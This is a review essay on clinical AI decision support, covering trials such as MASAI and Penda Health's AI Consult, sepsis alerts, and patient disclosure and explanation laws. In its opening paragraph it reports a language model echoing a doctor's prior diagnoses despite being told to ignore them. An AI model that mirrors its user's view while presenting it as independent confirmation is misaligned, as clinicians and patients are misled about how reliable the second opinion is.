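When the doctor goes first, the AI's second opinion can also be less independent, because a language model may anchor on what the doctor has written. In a sample of 58 cases from the GPT-4 trial, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor had gone first, but in only 3% when the AI had. The researchers had told the model to ignore the doctor's answer while it made its own analysis. A doctor may therefore take the AI's agreement as independent confirmation when the model has partly repeated the doctor's own view. The title of *Clinician input steers AI toward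 accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) suggests that this influence can be useful when the doctor is right but dangerous when the doctor is wrong.

Software could prevent both kinds of anchoring by running the AI's analysis on the case alone, storing the result, and revealing it only after the doctor has entered a diagnosis. A trial would need to compare this design with showing the same stored analysis at the start, and include cases in which the AI is wrong.

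## Trials and observation of systems in use

Experiments on prepared cases can count wrong answers but can't measure the resulting harm to patients. A literature search found no trial that randomly assigned clinicians to use the same system with or without explanations and compared their patients' outcomes, though a single search can miss one.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* comes closest to testing explanations in actual care. It studied an insulin-dosing model that Zhongshan Hospital began using in December 2022. Eight clinicians chose doses without the model, with its recommendation, and with its recommendation plus an explanation. But they worked from the records of 40 patients, so their choices did not affect anyone's care. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, six ophthalmologists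 graded retinal images for diabetic damage. Explanations made them faster but added little to the accuracy they reached with the AI's prediction alone.

The trials that follow patients compare care with AI to care without it. They can show whether clinicians work safely with a system they don't fully understand, but they can't separate the effect of the system's explanations from the effect of its advice.

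### Breast screening with scores and marks

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with a program called Transpara, which gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. In the Transpara group, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. This cut the number of readings by 44%.

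Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that radiologists saw a risk score on the screen for every examination. If the score was 8 or higher, which happened in about 30% of cases, the radiologist could also see marks on suspicious areas, but only after reading the images without them. For the rest, the radiologist saw only the score. The software also flagged the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, and the researchers told radiologists to recall these women for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

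A mark is a partial explanation, because it shows where the program found something suspicious but not what made it suspicious. A radiologist can check it in seconds by looking at the same spot. The score gives even less information about the individual woman, but a radiologist who knows how common cancer is at each score can treat the score as a reason to look harder or to hesitate before recalling her. The researchers intended this influence, writing in a passage quoted by Imaging Technology News (2025) that they gave radiologists the scores and marks "to introduce a beneficial bias".

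The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. They usually have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the final results in January 2026. The table also includes the number of cancers found at screening, taken from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

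| | Screening with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but this could easily be chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and narrowly did.

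The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mostly from extra cancers that radiologists found at screening, some of which might never have harmed the women. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

MASAI is good evidence that radiologists can screen safely with a program whose reasoning they can't follow, even with far fewer second readings. But the trial tested one program on one make of mammography machine, and a small group of mostly experienced radiologists at a single hospital read the mammograms. It also can't show how much the marks contributed, because the AI group got the triage, scores, marks and recall instruction together.

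### Other trials of decision support

Evidence from other trials is weaker. *Impact of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026) pooled five randomised trials and found a standardised mean difference of 0.18 in favour of AI (95% confidence interval, 0.003 to 0.362). With a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that is a gain of about two points. Without one of the five trials, the result is no longer significant. The review's estimated range for the effect in a new setting is −0.24 to 0.60, so some systems might make clinicians less accurate.

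Even this modest figure needs caution, because the review's numbers are hard to reconcile. Its four trials of image-reading systems average 0.38. The fifth trial found almost no effect, but with only 58 participants it seems too small to lower the overall average to 0.18. The total of 12,657 participants also combines patients in some trials with physicians in another.

The review pooled data on diagnostic accuracy, not patient outcomes. It says that one of the X-ray systems gives a probability for each type of abnormality and that the general medicine tool gives a ranked list of diagnoses. Outputs like these give a clinician the system's conclusion and, at most, an indication of its strength.

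How a system fits into clinicians' work may matter more than how well it explains its output. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* found that decision support did better when hospitals built it into the workflow than when it only displayed alerts. In a study of 6,848 American patients with pneumonia, a built-in tool was associated with 38% lower odds of death within 30 days. In another study, a model prompted clinicians to talk with seriously ill patients about their wishes, and the share of patients with a recorded conversation rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. These studies differ in many other ways, so they can't establish that building the tools into the workflow caused the better results.

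Sepsis alerts also changed treatment in a randomised trial in Thailand, described in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*. When staff had the alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. Only three of the 11 studies in that review examined what happened in care rather than diagnostic accuracy alone.

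### A sepsis alert with starred reasons

TREWS, the sepsis alert from Johns Hopkins, gives reasons by putting stars beside the most influential measurements. The software chooses them by replacing each measurement with the population average and calculating how much the predicted risk changes.

Clinicians responded to TREWS alerts far more often than they do to most alerts. Henry and colleagues report that over two years at five hospitals, the system screened 469,419 encounters and raised 31,591 alerts. Clinicians recorded a judgement on 89% of the alerts, and on 53% within an hour. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they judged. With most comparable systems, clinicians respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts, and staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic sepsis model's alerts in 2023.

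*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the use of TREWS was followed by fewer deaths from sepsis, shorter organ failure and faster antibiotics. The paper calls the study a trial, but the review of early warning systems classes it as a cohort study, in which researchers observe patients without assigning them to groups at random. In such a study, the effect of an alert can be hard to separate from other differences in care. For example, staff who answer alerts quickly may also be more attentive in other ways.

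The stars may have helped, but no comparison group used TREWS without them. The hospitals had other advantages. Staff could verify each alert against a sign of organ trouble, and the developers met clinicians before launch, recruited local champions, attended staff meetings and added a button for questions. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* argues that this work with clinicians was a major reason for the system's success.

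### A language model that checks clinicians' notes

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's supervised internship. At several points in a visit, Penda's record system sends the clinician's notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action. Green means no concerns. Yellow puts a bell on the screen, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician still decides what to do.

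*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied this tool, called AI Consult, over 39,849 visits. Penda gave it to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool then reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, or one diagnostic error avoided in about 18 visits and one treatment error in about 14. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not significant.

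The reviewers could judge only what clinicians had written down. Because AI Consult also prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the reviewers.

A randomised trial led by researchers outside both organisations had less encouraging results. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 Penda patients between April and July 2025 and reported the findings in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and between clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8%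 higher. Any benefit is therefore probably modest. Expert reviewers again rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly in the AI group.

Both studies also show how clinicians responded to warnings that came with reasons. In the first month of Penda's rollout, clinicians with AI Consult left red warnings unresolved nearly as often as colleagues who couldn't see the warnings. Penda checked the warnings and found them generally sound. It then coached clinicians, told each one how they compared with their peers, and asked respected colleagues to explain how they used the tool. The share of unresolved warnings then fell substantially.

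Every warning had included a reason from the start, so reasons alone were evidently not enough to make clinicians act. Coaching may not explain all of the change, because Penda also made the software faster and adjusted its thresholds during the first month.

In the randomised trial, experts examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases. The main problem in these clinics seems to have been that clinicians often didn't act fully on good advice, whereas in many laboratory experiments they were too ready to accept bad advice. The experts may have judged some clinicians too harshly, since notes don't always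 record why a patient went without a test or a drug.

In individual cases, AI Consult can help when a clinician acts on its advice. Njeri, a clinical officer interviewed by Michigan Public (2026), credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's possible heart defect. She heard an abnormal sound through her stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Njeri did not need to know how GPT-4o worked because she could examine the child herself.

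Neither Penda study can show whether the written reasons made a difference, because clinicians in the comparison groups saw no warnings at all. Penda could test this fairly easily, because GPT-4o returns the reason separately from the colour and the suggested action. The software could hide the reason from a random half of clinicians and leave the rest of the warning unchanged.

A trial of whether showing clinicians the reasons for an AI system's warnings improves patient outcomes would have to be very large. Suppose treatment fails for 2% of patients, and showing the reasons would prevent one in ten of those failures. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need about 73,000 patients in each group, and more because each clinician treats many patients. They would need far fewer to test whether the reasons helped clinicians follow sound warnings and reject unsound ones.

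### What clinicians rely on

All 20 clinicians whom Henry and colleagues interviewed preferred TREWS to the hospital's old sepsis alert, even though the old alert was much easier to understand. It appeared whenever a patient had at least two standard signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction, a rule anyone could check by hand. But it was often wrong, and it kept repeating after staff had settled the diagnosis. Most of the clinicians could not say how TREWS's logic differed from the old alert's, and some wrongly believed that TREWS also compared measurements with fixed limits.

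These clinicians had learned to trust TREWS by watching how it behaved with different patients, listening to colleagues and reading about its validation. They also checked its alerts at the bedside. One emergency physician said the system "can't help you with what it can't see". When asked what would persuade them to act on an alert before any symptoms appeared, the clinicians suggested evidence from clinical trials, or the experience of dismissing an alert and later finding that the patient had sepsis. Misunderstanding the model did not stop them from using it, but we can't tell from interviews whether the misunderstanding ever led someone to dismiss a good alert.

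Explanations may matter more when a system is new. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 doctors and nurses in Australian intensive care. The clinicians valued explanations most for complex or unfamiliar cases, and some thought junior staff needed them more than senior staff did. They expected explanations to help establish trust at first and to become less important with experience, but none of them had used AI decision support at work.

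The researchers also showed these clinicians a prototype in which two explanation methods gave different reasons for the same alert. In one case, only one method listed the vital sign that had triggered the hospital's alarm. The clinicians were not very worried by the disagreement as long as the alert was right. That was reasonable in this exercise, because they already knew it was right. A clinician at the bedside might be reading the reasons to find out whether the alert is right, and two conflicting lists would be little help.

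For *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025), Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic as they tried out a model on invented patient records. The model estimates which of four treatment programmes suits a patient. The psychologists liked seeing how uncertain it was and which answers counted for and against each option. But they would trust it only for low-risk tasks, such as screening before an interview, and only if the clinic had a separate procedure for flagging suicide risk. They also wanted regular reports on its performance.

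Data on how often clinicians read the explanations they are shown are hard to find. Users of TREWS said they had little time to explore them. Penda's software recorded whether a clinician had resolved a red warning, but a clinician who left one unresolved might have missed it, not read it, or disagreed with it. Hospitals could learn more by logging when clinicians open an explanation and what they do next.

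### Mistakes that incident reports miss

Incident reports and recalls could in principle show whether patients have been harmed because someone misunderstood an AI system, but there is very little published evidence that they do. The recall analysis that Abulibdeh and colleagues cite reports how many devices companies recalled and how soon. These figures do not distinguish devices that miscalculated from devices whose output people misread.

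Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, argue that incident reports will systematically miss errors that clinicians make because an AI system flagged nothing. Suppose a program that detects 95% of lung nodules finds nothing on an X-ray, so the radiologist looks less carefully and misses a nodule. Whoever reports the incident will write that the radiologist overlooked it, and will have no reason to mention the program, because it gave no wrong advice. Karraz and Shahin expect this problem to grow as clinicians trust a system more, because they will be more reassured when it finds nothing.

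Their paper is theoretical and has no data on how often this happens. But the eye-tracking study of breast examinations, in which readers found fewer of the cancers the AI had missed, suggests the risk is real. These errors occur when the AI gives no alert, so explanations that come with alerts can't prevent them.

AI Consult may even encourage such errors, because its green tick, which means "no concerns", could reassure a clinician who has missed an illness. Penda added the tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether a warning would appear. Korom and colleagues found no safety report in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm, but a search for harmful advice could overlook a missed diagnosis that followed a green tick. Agweyu and colleagues used a broader check, in which independent reviewers examined all 27 hospital admissions and six deaths in the trial and linked none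 of them to the tool.

MASAI shows how to detect such errors without relying on anyone to report them. It counted every interval cancer in both groups, including any that radiologists missed because a low score reassured them. Hospitals can't run a trial for every product, but they can check later diagnoses in a sample of patients for whom the system raised no alert. They could also use incident forms to record what the system displayed, even if it displayed nothing, and how the clinician interpreted that.

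### Staged review by physicians

A hospital can also protect patients by checking an AI's decisions instead of explaining them. For example, if an AI prescribes mild skin creams, a physician could approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the next 400 patients' prescriptions afterwards, and then check only a regular sample.

This would limit the harm a mistake can do and produce evidence about how often mistakes happen, but the samples are small. If physicians found no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). After 500 patients without an error, it could still be as high as 0.6%. That may be acceptable for skin creams, but not for a drug that could kill someone if the AI prescribed it wrongly. After the first stage, physicians would also find mistakes only once patients had their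 prescriptions.

The safeguard would work only if physicians kept judging each case for themselves instead of approving prescriptions out of habit. The hospital could check this by adding a few fictitious patients with deliberately wrong prescriptions to the first stage and counting how many of those prescriptions the physicians reject.

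## What patients are told, and what it changes

Physicians can review only a sample of an AI system's decisions, but patients are present for most decisions about their own care. They also know things that their records leave out or get wrong, so informed patients might catch mistakes others have missed. That depends on what the hospital tells them and whether they can act on it.

### Notice, performance and reasons

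A hospital can tell a patient that it used AI, how well the system works, or why the system produced this patient's result.

Patients who are told that AI was used can ask whether a person checked the output. They might also seek care from a different provider, an option the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) mentions in discussing a Texas disclosure law. But disclosure alone gives patients no basis for that choice, because it doesn't show whether the system does better or worse than the care they would otherwise get.

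A woman invited for breast screening might be put off if she is told only that AI will be used. She might accept it if she also learns that AI-supported screening in the MASAI trial found more cancers than standard double reading, with the same specificity.

Patients who are told the reasons for an AI recommendation can correct errors in the information behind it. If a man is told that a recommendation is based on him taking a blood thinner, he can say that he stopped last month.

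### Disclosure laws in California and Texas

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce messages to patients about clinical matters. Each message must carry a disclaimer that AI generated it. It must also explain clearly how to reach a human, according to ArentFox Schiff's *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers' AI-Generated Patient Communications*.

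The law exempts any message that a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed. A doctor who glances at an AI-drafted reply and presses "send" doesn't have to mention the AI. Like the American exemption for decision-support software, this exemption relies on clinicians to notice errors. The law covers only communications with patients, so a sepsis alert shown only to a nurse would not require a disclaimer.

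Texas has two laws on telling patients about AI. Since 1 September 2025, one of them, SB 1188, has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients and to review any records the AI creates (Pierce, *New Law Requires Texas Physicians to Disclose AI, Provide Guardians EHR Access*). The law also covers treatment recommendations based on a patient's medical record, so it probably reaches many tools that patients never see. Each violation can cost between $5,000 and $250,000 (Texas Medical Association, *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*).

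The second law, HB 149, has applied since 1 January 2026 and appears in the state code as the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025). Providers must give notice by the date they first provide the service or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible. The notice must be conspicuous and in plain language, but it can be a link to a web page. It must state that the person "is interacting with an artificial intelligence system", which fits a chatbot better than a risk score. Patients can't sue under this law. Only the attorney general can seek a civil penalty, and only after giving the provider 60 days to fix the problem.

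None of these laws requires a provider to tell patients how accurate a system is or why it produced a result.

### Informed consent

The older doctrine of informed consent could require more. American doctors must disclose anything material to a reasonable patient's decision to accept care. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) quotes a *JAMA* article by the law professor Michelle Mello and colleagues, who apply this test to AI. They cite surveys in which 60% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable with a physician relying on AI, and 63% said it was very true that they would want to be notified of its use. The use of AI therefore seems material to many patients' decisions about care.

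However, doctors don't usually mention automatic electrocardiogram readers or reference software, which also affect treatment. People who report discomfort in a survey might still accept a scan or a drug. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, says in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that there is little case law and that current doctrine does not necessarily require disclosure in most cases.

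### The European right to an explanation

European law goes further in requiring reasons, but only for some decisions. In the leading case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which would not adequately explain the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the February 2025 ruling.

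The Court of Justice of the European Union held that, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to an automated decision can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a company can't satisfy the duty by handing over a formula or describing every step of the calculation. The court suggested that showing how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. In a hospital, an example-based explanation could do this.

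The words "actually applied" seem to require a faithful explanation. A language model's plausible account of another model's score would probably not qualify, although the court did not consider such a case. The court also held that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect someone. It does not usually cover a decision a doctor makes by weighing a risk score with other evidence. The boundary is not completely clear. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court treated a score as a decision in itself if a lender drew strongly on it. The same reasoning might apply to a hospital score that staff follow almost automatically.

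Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, someone who believes that a decision made with AI's help has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that made it to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to only one of the Act's two groups of high-risk uses, a list that includes emergency triage. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* places medical devices in the other group, so Article 86 does not seem to cover software that reads scans or predicts sepsis.

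The right's starting date is also uncertain. In July 2026 the EU published Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which enacted the delays negotiators had agreed in May. Under the amended Article 113, most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, apparently including Article 86. But the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply to the separate list until 2 December 2027, so patients may be unable to use the right before then.

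| Law | Notice of AI | How well it works | Reasons for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | Yes, on clinical messages that no clinician has reviewed | No | No |
| Texas SB 1188 | Yes, for diagnostic use | No | No |
| Texas HB 149 | Yes, for health services | No | No |
| American informed consent | Usually not | Only if material to the decision | Only if material to the decision |
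| GDPR | Yes, for solely automated decisions | Not specifically | Yes, for the same decisions |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, on request, for listed high-risk uses | No | The main elements of the decision |

### Matching disclosure to risk

Mello and colleagues think hospitals should vary disclosure with the risk of harm and the patient's ability to act on the information. They argue that disclosing every tool would be impractical, could overwhelm patients and could erode their trust, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*. For example, a patient can act on the information when choosing between a therapy chatbot and a therapist, but may have no choice when a hospital runs every head scan through the same triage software, especially in an emergency.

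Patients may want to know about AI used in their care even if they can't refuse it. For *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* (2026), Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues interviewed 20 members of patient advisory councils in a large American hospital network. On a scale from 1 to 5, the members gave an average rating of 4.48 to informing all patients about how AI is used in their care and 3.33 to a right to opt out. Stein and colleagues argue that it is paternalistic to withhold notice because it might upset people.

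They propose three levels. Low-risk systems need only a general written notice. Intermediate systems, such as software that records a consultation and drafts the note, need the patient's agreement. High-risk systems need full informed consent, with a discussion of risks, benefits and alternatives. Intermediate systems also need full informed consent if refusing them would increase the patient's risk, as refusing a chatbot shown to improve treatment for depression might.

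The proposal depends on hospitals knowing how risky their systems are. Stein and colleagues assign the levels partly by reliability, which many hospitals have not measured on their own patients. A vendor's average that overstates a system's reliability at a particular hospital could therefore move it into the group that needs only a line on a website. The people interviewed were also unusual, since 81% of those who completed the initial survey had at least a bachelor's degree and 95% were white.

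Other critics think even modest disclosure goes too far. They compare using AI to consulting a colleague, which doctors do without telling the patient. Stein and colleagues reply that AI is harder to explain, has a less consistent record of benefit, and usually prompts an action without the doctor asking. The last point also applies to old rule-based alerts, which hospitals don't disclose, so it can't on its own justify treating AI differently.

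*Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, a focus group study, also reports a concern that if disclosure were burdensome, some doctors might not look things up at all, which could be more dangerous. One bioinformatician in the study asked whether a surgeon should have to seek permission for a particular type of suture, or a doctor on call disclose having looked something up at night.

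### Accuracy against explanation

People asked in a survey whether they want explanations can say yes without giving anything up. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries that had to weigh explanations against accuracy. The juries met in England in 2019, each with 18 members of the public who spent five days hearing experts and deliberating. They compared three imaginary systems. One was less accurate than a human expert but fully explained its decisions, one was as accurate as the expert and gave a partial explanation, and one was more accurate than the expert but explained nothing.

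| Decision | Chose full explanation | Chose partial explanation | Chose highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching a kidney to a patient | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Dealing with a criminal offence | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Some jurors compared the patient in the kidney decision to a lottery winner, who needs to know that they have won but not what order the balls came up in. In the other two cases, jurors valued explanations partly because a rejected applicant or an offender could learn from them. A few saw similar benefits in medicine, such as advice on avoiding another stroke. Others worried about who would be held responsible for a fatal mistake.

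The juries show that people don't always insist on an explanation. But the designers set the accuracy levels to make the choice clear, and in practice an interpretable model may be just as accurate. The choice of witnesses may also have influenced the votes, because the health witnesses included a kidney patient waiting for a transplant, while the witnesses on jobs and crime were users of such systems.

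A Danish experiment seems to contradict the juries. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) asked 1,027 adults to choose repeatedly between hospital AI systems that differed in six ways, then calculated how much each feature influenced their choices. A physician's responsibility for the final decision accounted for 46.8% of the total weight, explanation for 27.3%, testing for discrimination for 14.8% and performance for only 6.6%. Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 596 people in Singapore in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. Responsibility had less weight there than in Denmark, at 31.5%, but explanation had almost the same weight, at 27.7%.

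The results differ largely because the studies offered people different options. How much a feature affects people's choices depends on the gap between the best and worst versions on offer. Every system in the Danish and Singaporean experiments was at least as good as a doctor, so people could choose a good explanation without risking worse care than they already had. The jurors had to accept a system worse than an expert to get a full explanation.

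An American experiment supports this interpretation. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 adults to choose between imaginary visits in which AI diagnosed a rash. Some of the systems were worse than a general practitioner. The figures show how much each feature of a visit raised the chance that someone would choose it.

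| Feature of the visit | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist, instead of worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist, instead of worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner, instead of worse | 19.1 |
| A clinician present | 18.4 |
| Training data that represent the US population, instead of no information | 11.9 |
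| FDA approval | 11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic | 11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | 7.8 |

The AI's performance mattered most overall, but moving from an AI as good as a general practitioner to one better than a specialist added only 13.4 points, less than a clinician's presence did. Americans seem to share the Danes' priorities for systems at least as good as an ordinary doctor. The experiment did not test explanations.

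It also raises doubts about whether patients would use performance information well. Local certification had the smallest effect, although a test on the hospital's own patients is the most relevant evidence. People were also no less likely to choose a system trained mostly on wealthy white men than one with no information about its training data. They may have assumed the worst when given no information, or not known what the disclosed flaw meant for them.

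Patients also disagree about whether they need to know that AI was used. In the focus groups and interviews for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one man compared AI to a plumber's tools, which he doesn't ask about. Another wanted to know when a machine had influenced his doctor's opinion.

### What labelling changes

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments, with 2,280 participants in total, on how people respond when told that AI was involved in medical advice. Everyone read the same advice, but the researchers attributed it to a physician, an AI, or a physician using AI. Participants who thought AI had been involved rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, even when a physician was also involved.

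The same team later showed 1,276 American adults an invented advertisement for a family doctor. Participants thought less of doctors whose advertisements mentioned AI, even if the doctors used it only for administration, and were less willing to make an appointment with them.

A label that makes people more cautious improves safety only if their extra caution is directed at bad advice. Suppose 1,000 patients get advice that is right 90% of the time, and a label cuts the share who follow it from 80% to 70%, whether the advice is right or wrong. Ninety fewer patients then follow good advice, and ten fewer follow bad advice. The label does more harm than good unless following bad advice is more than nine times as harmful as ignoring good advice. None of these experiments measured whether people became better at telling good advice from bad.

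Labels seem to matter less for routine messages. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory group at Duke University Health System. Each read replies to invented messages about subjects such as a drug's side effects or a possible cancer on a scan. The study varied both who wrote the reply and who was named as its author. On a five-point scale, satisfaction was 0.30 points higher with replies AI had written than with those clinicians had written. Naming AI as the author lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with naming a human.

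A hospital could tell patients that it uses AI and still keep more than half of the gain in satisfaction from AI-written replies. But satisfaction does not show whether a reply was safe, and a patient who likes a kind, detailed message may be less likely to question it.

### Whether informed patients have prevented harm

Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, argues that patients add a layer of protection when they know about AI, can refuse or contest it, and can reach a human. Yu offers no evidence that this layer has prevented an injury, and neither do the surveys and labelling experiments, which measured preferences and opinions. An informed patient could prevent harm by refusing an unsafe system, asking a question that makes a clinician check, or correcting an error.

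Refusing AI protects a patient only if the alternative is safer. Judging by the MASAI trial, a woman who declined AI-supported screening for standard reading would get the less sensitive method. Refusing a poorly performing system could help, but a patient would need performance figures to recognise one. Yu points out that the right to refuse is also meaningless if the hospital has no reasonable alternative.

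Questions could help more often, because a patient can ask who checked the AI without knowing whether it is right. When asked, a busy clinician might look at the scan again, or might just say that everything is fine. Patients may also arrive with a wrong answer, since persuasive written explanations mislead lay people when the AI is wrong. Orson Xu, who led the skin experiments, suggests in an article by Columbia DBMI that health chatbots should help patients prepare observations, doubts and questions for the doctor instead of giving them a verdict.

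The best evidence is on patients correcting facts in their records, though it doesn't come from studies of AI. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes* (Bell and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 22,889 American patients who had read their doctors' notes. About 21% reported finding a mistake, and 42% of those considered it serious. Common examples involved diagnoses, medical history and medicines, all of which an AI system might use. The researchers did not verify every reported mistake or establish how many corrections prevented harm.

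This suggests that hospitals should show patients the facts a system used, even if staff can't explain how it calculated its result. A patient can notice that a drug is listed by mistake without understanding how a neural network weighs it. Patients could also check AI-written notes, where an invented symptom could affect later care. Checking would be much less useful for an image classifier, because a patient can't tell whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour.

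A hospital could test this by giving all patients the same notice and also giving a random half of them a short list of the facts the AI used. It would then count confirmed corrections, resulting changes in treatment, and any needed care that patients refused.

### Language, literacy and responsibility

Patients who struggle to read medical information or don't speak the clinic's language will benefit least from a written notice, and they are largely missing from the research. The American choice experiment included only English speakers with internet access, and van der Veer and colleagues recruited most of their jurors through a job website. A notice may not work for a patient who needs an interpreter, even if it works for a hospital's advisory council.

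*Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* proposes a way to tell patients about AI in 60 to 90 seconds. The clinician says that AI will assist but a human remains responsible, then goes through a plain-language label that states the system's purpose and main limits, including any group for whom it works less well. The patient repeats the main points in their own words and can choose a human-only review. Doing this with 20 patients a day would take a doctor 20 to 30 minutes, which is a good reason to reserve it for higher-risk systems.

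AI could also help explain medical records. In *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations*, 54 people gave 270 ratings of AI-written explanations, preferring them to the original notes in 70% of the ratings, and answered 98% of factual questions correctly. But a person can understand a clear explanation and still not know that it contains an error, particularly if they can't read the original.

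Some patients can't act as a check on AI. Yu mentions people who are unconscious or delirious, young children, and emergencies in which a discussion would delay treatment. Relatives may disagree with one another or with the clinician about whether to use AI. A safety plan that relies on patients to object would protect these patients least.

Disclosure could also shift blame onto the patients who do receive a notice. The bioethicist Kayte Spector-Bagdady and Alex John London call this risk "disclosure as absolution". Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* describes how patients must sign long forms, which they rarely read or understand, or go without care at that clinic. If an AI system later causes harm, the hospital may point to the form, even though the patient had no way to test the system or choose a different one.

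Hospitals can reduce this risk by naming the clinician who remains responsible and a person the patient can contact. The public seems to want a doctor to be responsible for the decision, since people in both Denmark and Singapore gave this more weight than any other feature. Hospitals should also not ask patients to accept the risk of faults that the hospital could have found in a silent trial.
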